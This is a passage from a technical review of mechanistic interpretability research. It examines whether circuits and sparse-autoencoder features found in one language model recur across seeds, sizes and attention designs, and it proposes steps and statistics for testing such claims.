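Merullo and colleagues found all of these components in GPT-2 medium too. They also found that 25 of the 32 most important heads for this task were among the most important for a quite different task, naming the colour of an object from a list. The recurring components may therefore carry out a general method for picking one item out of several, rather than one specific to indirect objects.

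*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. For each of four simple tasks, the paper used an automated search for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections were disrupted. In most of the models, induction heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens, regardless of model size.

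The heads that performed a given function in a circuit sometimes changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, while other heads took over. To see whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads responsible for each step of the indirect object circuit and compared the damage with that from disabling every head that could feed into the same step. The responsible heads generally accounted for more than half of the damage, and this share stayed fairly stable through training and in models up to 2.8 billion parameters. Some details differed between models. Pythia-160M didn't use one type of head that larger models used to detect repeated names, and larger models generally had larger circuits.

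This is good evidence that the algorithm can stay the same while its components change, but only for simple tasks and one family of models. All the Pythia models had the same training data, which could explain why they learned things at similar times.

Pythia and GPT-2 differ more clearly. Both have heads that lower the score of a name that has already appeared. In GPT-2 small, these heads also lower the score of the right name, which makes the model worse at the task, while in Pythia they help because they mainly lower the score of the wrong name. Circuits can also differ within a family. Merullo and colleagues found that the equivalent head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated name and contributes more to the right answer than any other head, so in this respect GPT-2 medium is more like Pythia than like GPT-2 small.

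The same function can be in different layers even in models that differ only in their random seed. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) compared how nine copies of Pythia-14M, trained with different seeds, tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In every copy, performance changed sharply at similar points in training, and the largest changes in attention to the helpful word ("marinated" or "friendly") came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the attention head that attended to that word most was in layer 3 in about half of the copies and in layer 4 in the rest.

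A researcher who had studied one copy of Pythia-14M could have predicted when in training a similar attention head would appear in another copy, but not where in the network. The evidence is limited because Pythia-14M is tiny and not very good at the task. Rivière and Trott also disabled the key heads to confirm that they mattered, but did not repeat this test in the nine copies of the main model. They found heads in Pythia-410M that worked in a wider range of sentences than any in Pythia-14M, which suggests that a larger model may develop more general versions of a small model's components.

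### Does attention design matter more than size?

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that a model's attention design affects the shape of its circuits more than the model's size does. In standard attention, each head has its own keys and values, which determine what the head can find in earlier tokens and what it copies from them. In grouped-query attention, which many recent models use to save memory, several heads share one set of keys and values.

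Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped kind. For each task, he counted how many heads he had to remove, starting with the most important, to cause 80% of the possible damage:

| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
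| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Pythia and Qwen2.5 clearly differ, and the gap between them is much larger than any consistent effect of size. But this doesn't show that attention design is the cause. The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges, and the fact-recall test used different prompts for each. With only one family for each type of attention, the study is closer to a comparison of two cases than of six, and adding more sizes of Pythia and Qwen2.5 wouldn't help identify which difference is responsible.

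The counts are also not directly comparable. In these Qwen2.5 models, six or seven heads share each set of keys and values, so removing one shared set disrupts all of them at once. Some of the apparent concentration could come from disrupting more heads at a time. In the two bigger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both indirect objects and facts was in the first layer. Damage there might disrupt the model's processing of text in general, rather than a circuit for either task. Venkatesh found that removing heads in other layers had little effect, but that doesn't rule this out.

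Some of the measurements also look unreliable. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, but Tigges and colleagues found induction heads contributing to that model's indirect object circuit. For fact recall in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, Venkatesh's paper gives the count as one in a table and eight in the text.

The result is still a useful warning, because much of what researchers know about circuits comes from GPT-2 and Pythia, while many newer models use grouped-query attention. Testing whether attention design is responsible would require training matched models that differ only in that design, as Venkatesh suggests, and counting the affected heads the same way in both.

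## How should a claim be tested before it is extended to other models?

Several researchers argue that a mechanism found in one network should not be assumed to exist in others until someone has looked for it there. Chughtai and colleagues studied how networks learn group operations and concluded that reverse engineering single networks is not enough to understand how networks in general perform a task.

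Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compares the problem to sampling. A psychologist tests a few dozen people to learn about people in general, and has to ask whether they are representative. Interpretability researchers also study a few models and want to learn about many, but they have no agreed way to say which population of models their sample stands for. Trott suggests five respects in which components of two models might correspond:

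- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Position:** they are at a similar depth in the network.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relations:** they connect to other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models. The heads tended to appear after about 2 billion tokens in models of every size. Their growth over training correlated on average at 0.99 between seeds of the same model and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. Their position varied more, as it did for the heads that Rivière and Trott studied. But Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

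In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) urge AI researchers to study how training produces behaviour. They say that most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single point in its training. They want researchers to confirm mechanisms throughout training and in different settings, and to describe them at a level that stays the same across those settings. They cite, among other examples, neurons that respond to a single class of output, which looked like a promising way to interpret networks until later work found that they harmed performance and were left over from early training.

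Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that the level of description is a hypothesis. Researchers tend to assume that a computation is organised at the level where their method gave promising results, whether that is neurons, features or circuits. Hu and colleagues recommend checking neighbouring levels and looking for what stays constant across random seeds.

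### Do researchers follow this advice?

Testing a claim before extending it to other models is currently a recommendation, not an established practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the field's standards as "still evolving" and proposes a common framework for evaluating claims.

Lin and Liu (2026) come closest to an audit in *Position*. They looked for a section stating the assumptions behind a paper's causal claims and found none in ten papers. Two coders also found none in a set of 30, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so their result is weak evidence about what the papers contain. Lin and Liu also didn't count how many models or seeds each paper used.

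Papers that report consistent results "across seeds" may not have compared separately trained models. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) used five seeds to vary the starting point of a circuit search on one fixed Llama model. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used three seeds to vary the search and the example sentences, and *CircuitSteer* (2026) used two seeds to vary the sampled prompts. These are useful checks on the search, but they don't show whether a model retrained from scratch would have the same circuit.

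### A procedure

The recommendations above, together with the problems in earlier studies, suggest six steps.

1. **Say what the models are supposed to share.** The claim should name its level of description, such as the algorithm or the individual heads. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" refer to different quantities in different papers. The description of the function also needs testing. Rivière and Trott put the words "kind of" between an ambiguous noun and the adjective that clarified it, and found that the heads they had identified in Pythia-14M were sensitive to the adjective's position. It would have been too generous to say that these heads find the clarifying word wherever it is.

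2. **Choose what to vary, starting with the seed.** A claim that fails when only the seed changes can't hold for models in general. The next changes depend on how far the claim is meant to reach. A claim about transformers needs more than several copies of GPT-2.

3. **Fix the matching measure, threshold and baseline in advance.** Otherwise it is easy to settle on a threshold that gives the hoped-for answer. Random baselines also need repeating. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing one random set of heads from Pythia-1B moved the score on an induction test from 4% to 36%. Eight more random sets gave an average of only 8%, with a range from 0.65% to 28.3%.

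4. **Intervene in every model, and predict the result first.** Two components can behave alike without doing the same job. Removing a component shows whether it matters, but not what it does, and other components may compensate for the loss. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. A better test specifies which quantities should change and which should not.

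5. **Report failures and show each model separately.** Of the 50 Pythia training runs that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared in *PolyPythias* (2025), two had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with unusual accuracy. If a mechanism is missing from such a run, faulty training may be the reason, but readers should still know. Averages can hide failures too. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) warns that pooling model families makes estimates more precise but can conceal real differences between them.

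6. **Limit the claim to what was varied.** A head found in ten seeds of Pythia-160M supports a claim about Pythia-160M, not about language models.

### How many seeds are enough?

Chughtai and colleagues used four seeds for most of their comparisons and 50 to examine S5 more closely. A short calculation, which none of these papers includes, shows how much the number of seeds matters.

Suppose that a mechanism is missing from a fraction q of all training runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all have it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that still leaves at least a 5% chance of this happening is:

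q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs tested, all with the mechanism | Share of runs that could still lack it (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 50 | 6% |

A mechanism found in four runs out of four could therefore still be absent from about half of all runs. Such figures are upper limits, not estimates, and the true share of runs without the mechanism could be zero. The calculation also covers only runs of the same kind, so fifty seeds of one small transformer provide no such bound for a larger transformer or one trained on different data.

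### Testing the tool

Researchers usually compare two models by comparing what an interpretability tool produces for each, and the tool may be inconsistent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations from the same model, changing only the SAE's random seed. They then paired the features of two SAEs one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall.

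Each SAE feature has two directions, one for detecting it in the activations and one for writing it back. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Two SAEs trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Two smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear, accurate explanations, so a feature can be easy to interpret without being reproducible.

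The overlap depends on how researchers train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older design than with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. This raised the share of working features that recurred across seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also disabled about 90% of the features, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect much of the benefit comes from having fewer working features.

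Disagreement between SAEs may also matter less than the raw percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature in one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the other 95. Many features recurred in nearly every SAE, while a smaller group recurred in almost none.

Removing stable features damaged both the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number was meant to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features more often represented surface details, such as punctuation and word fragments.

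Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but as a group they covered much the same subspace, or set of directions, in each SAE. So when comparing models, it makes sense to start with features that reappear when the SAE is retrained, and to compare the others as groups.

The circuit found for a task can also depend on the method used and its settings. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applied two methods to the same models and tasks, and measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. One method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing two settings of a single method reduced the overlap with the typical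 circuit to 0.086.

A comparison between models needs a second run of the interpretability tool on the same model, as in the study that compared Pythia with Mamba. If two sparse autoencoders trained on one model share 30% of their features, a similar overlap between two models is not evidence that the models differ.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

It would help if researchers could compare two mechanisms without first having to describe them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test called Congruity, which estimates whether two models use the same algorithm for a task without identifying the algorithm. It has four steps:

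1. Make a variant of each model by changing components outside its circuit for the task. The variant should still use the same algorithm.
2. Run the models and their variants on the same inputs and record their activations.
3. Check whether the first model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second model. They count as close if a linear transformation, such as a rotation, nearly turns one set into the other.
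4. Do the same for the second model, then repeat everything with new variants.

Each model should always be closer to its own variant if the algorithms differ, and only about half the time if they are the same. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of the 2n comparisons in which a model was closer to its own variant. Over ten rounds, a count of 20 gives a score of 0, a count of 15 gives 0.5 and a count of 10 gives 1. One weakness is that the formula combines the counts for both models, so the score would also be 1 if the first model were always closer to its own variant and the second never were.

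Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on models whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Scores were high for models with the same algorithm and lower for models with different ones. The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so Congruity may also detect partial similarity.

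Sun and Toneva then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, where earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in training data, which could make their activations less alike even if their algorithms matched. Two pairings, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

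Another difficulty is that many explanations may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each as sets of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched. Both algorithms passed the standard causal test perfectly, and together they had 159 matching placements in the network.

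The problem got worse in larger networks, although training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. These are toy networks, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, and language models may be different. The researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

Sun and Toneva cite this result among their reasons for comparing models without naming an algorithm, but Congruity only partly avoids the problem. Researchers have to decide which components are outside the circuit to make the variants, and that decision is partly arbitrary if many circuits reproduce the behaviour equally well.

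Researchers extending a claim should test rival explanations in each new model as well as the favoured one. Méloux and colleagues note that having several valid explanations may not matter if each is good enough to predict and control the network. But explanations that lead to the same predictions for one network may lead to different predictions for another, so testing more networks is also a way to choose between them.

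### Is this too much to ask?

The most practical objection is cost. Few researchers can train a large language model once, let alone ten times, and the released sets of models with different seeds are small:

| Models | Runs | Available? |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters | 10 of each size | Yes |
| GPT-2, 124M and 355M parameters | 10 in total | Yes |
| BERT-base, an older kind of language model | 25 | Yes |
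| Llama-2-7B | 10 | No |

Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because larger models would have required too much computing. A mechanism that appeared in all ten runs of one Pythia size could still be missing from up to 26% of such runs. Trott adds that the available models are not a representative sample, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes.

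This is a good reason to make narrower claims, but not to skip the tests. Researchers can test whether a mechanism recurs across seeds in small models, then look for it in single copies of larger models from several families. The second step can't separate the effect of the seed from the effects of other differences between the models, but it can still show that a claim is false. Small models have some value as a guide, because Van der Wal and colleagues found that training followed similar phases in all five sizes they studied. However, different seeds of the same model agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

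Another objection is that automated tools will make generalisation unnecessary, because researchers could analyse each new model from scratch. Trott replies that they would still need a theory to make sense of the similarities and differences they found. The more immediate problem is that current tools produce different results for the same model, and automating them would not fix that.

Some claims don't depend on universality. An auditor who wants to know whether one deployed model contains a particular mechanism doesn't need to find it in models trained from other seeds, and Trott accepts that generalisation doesn't matter for this kind of research. The auditor would still need to check the tool, test the mechanism by intervention, and repeat the work whenever the developer retrained the model.
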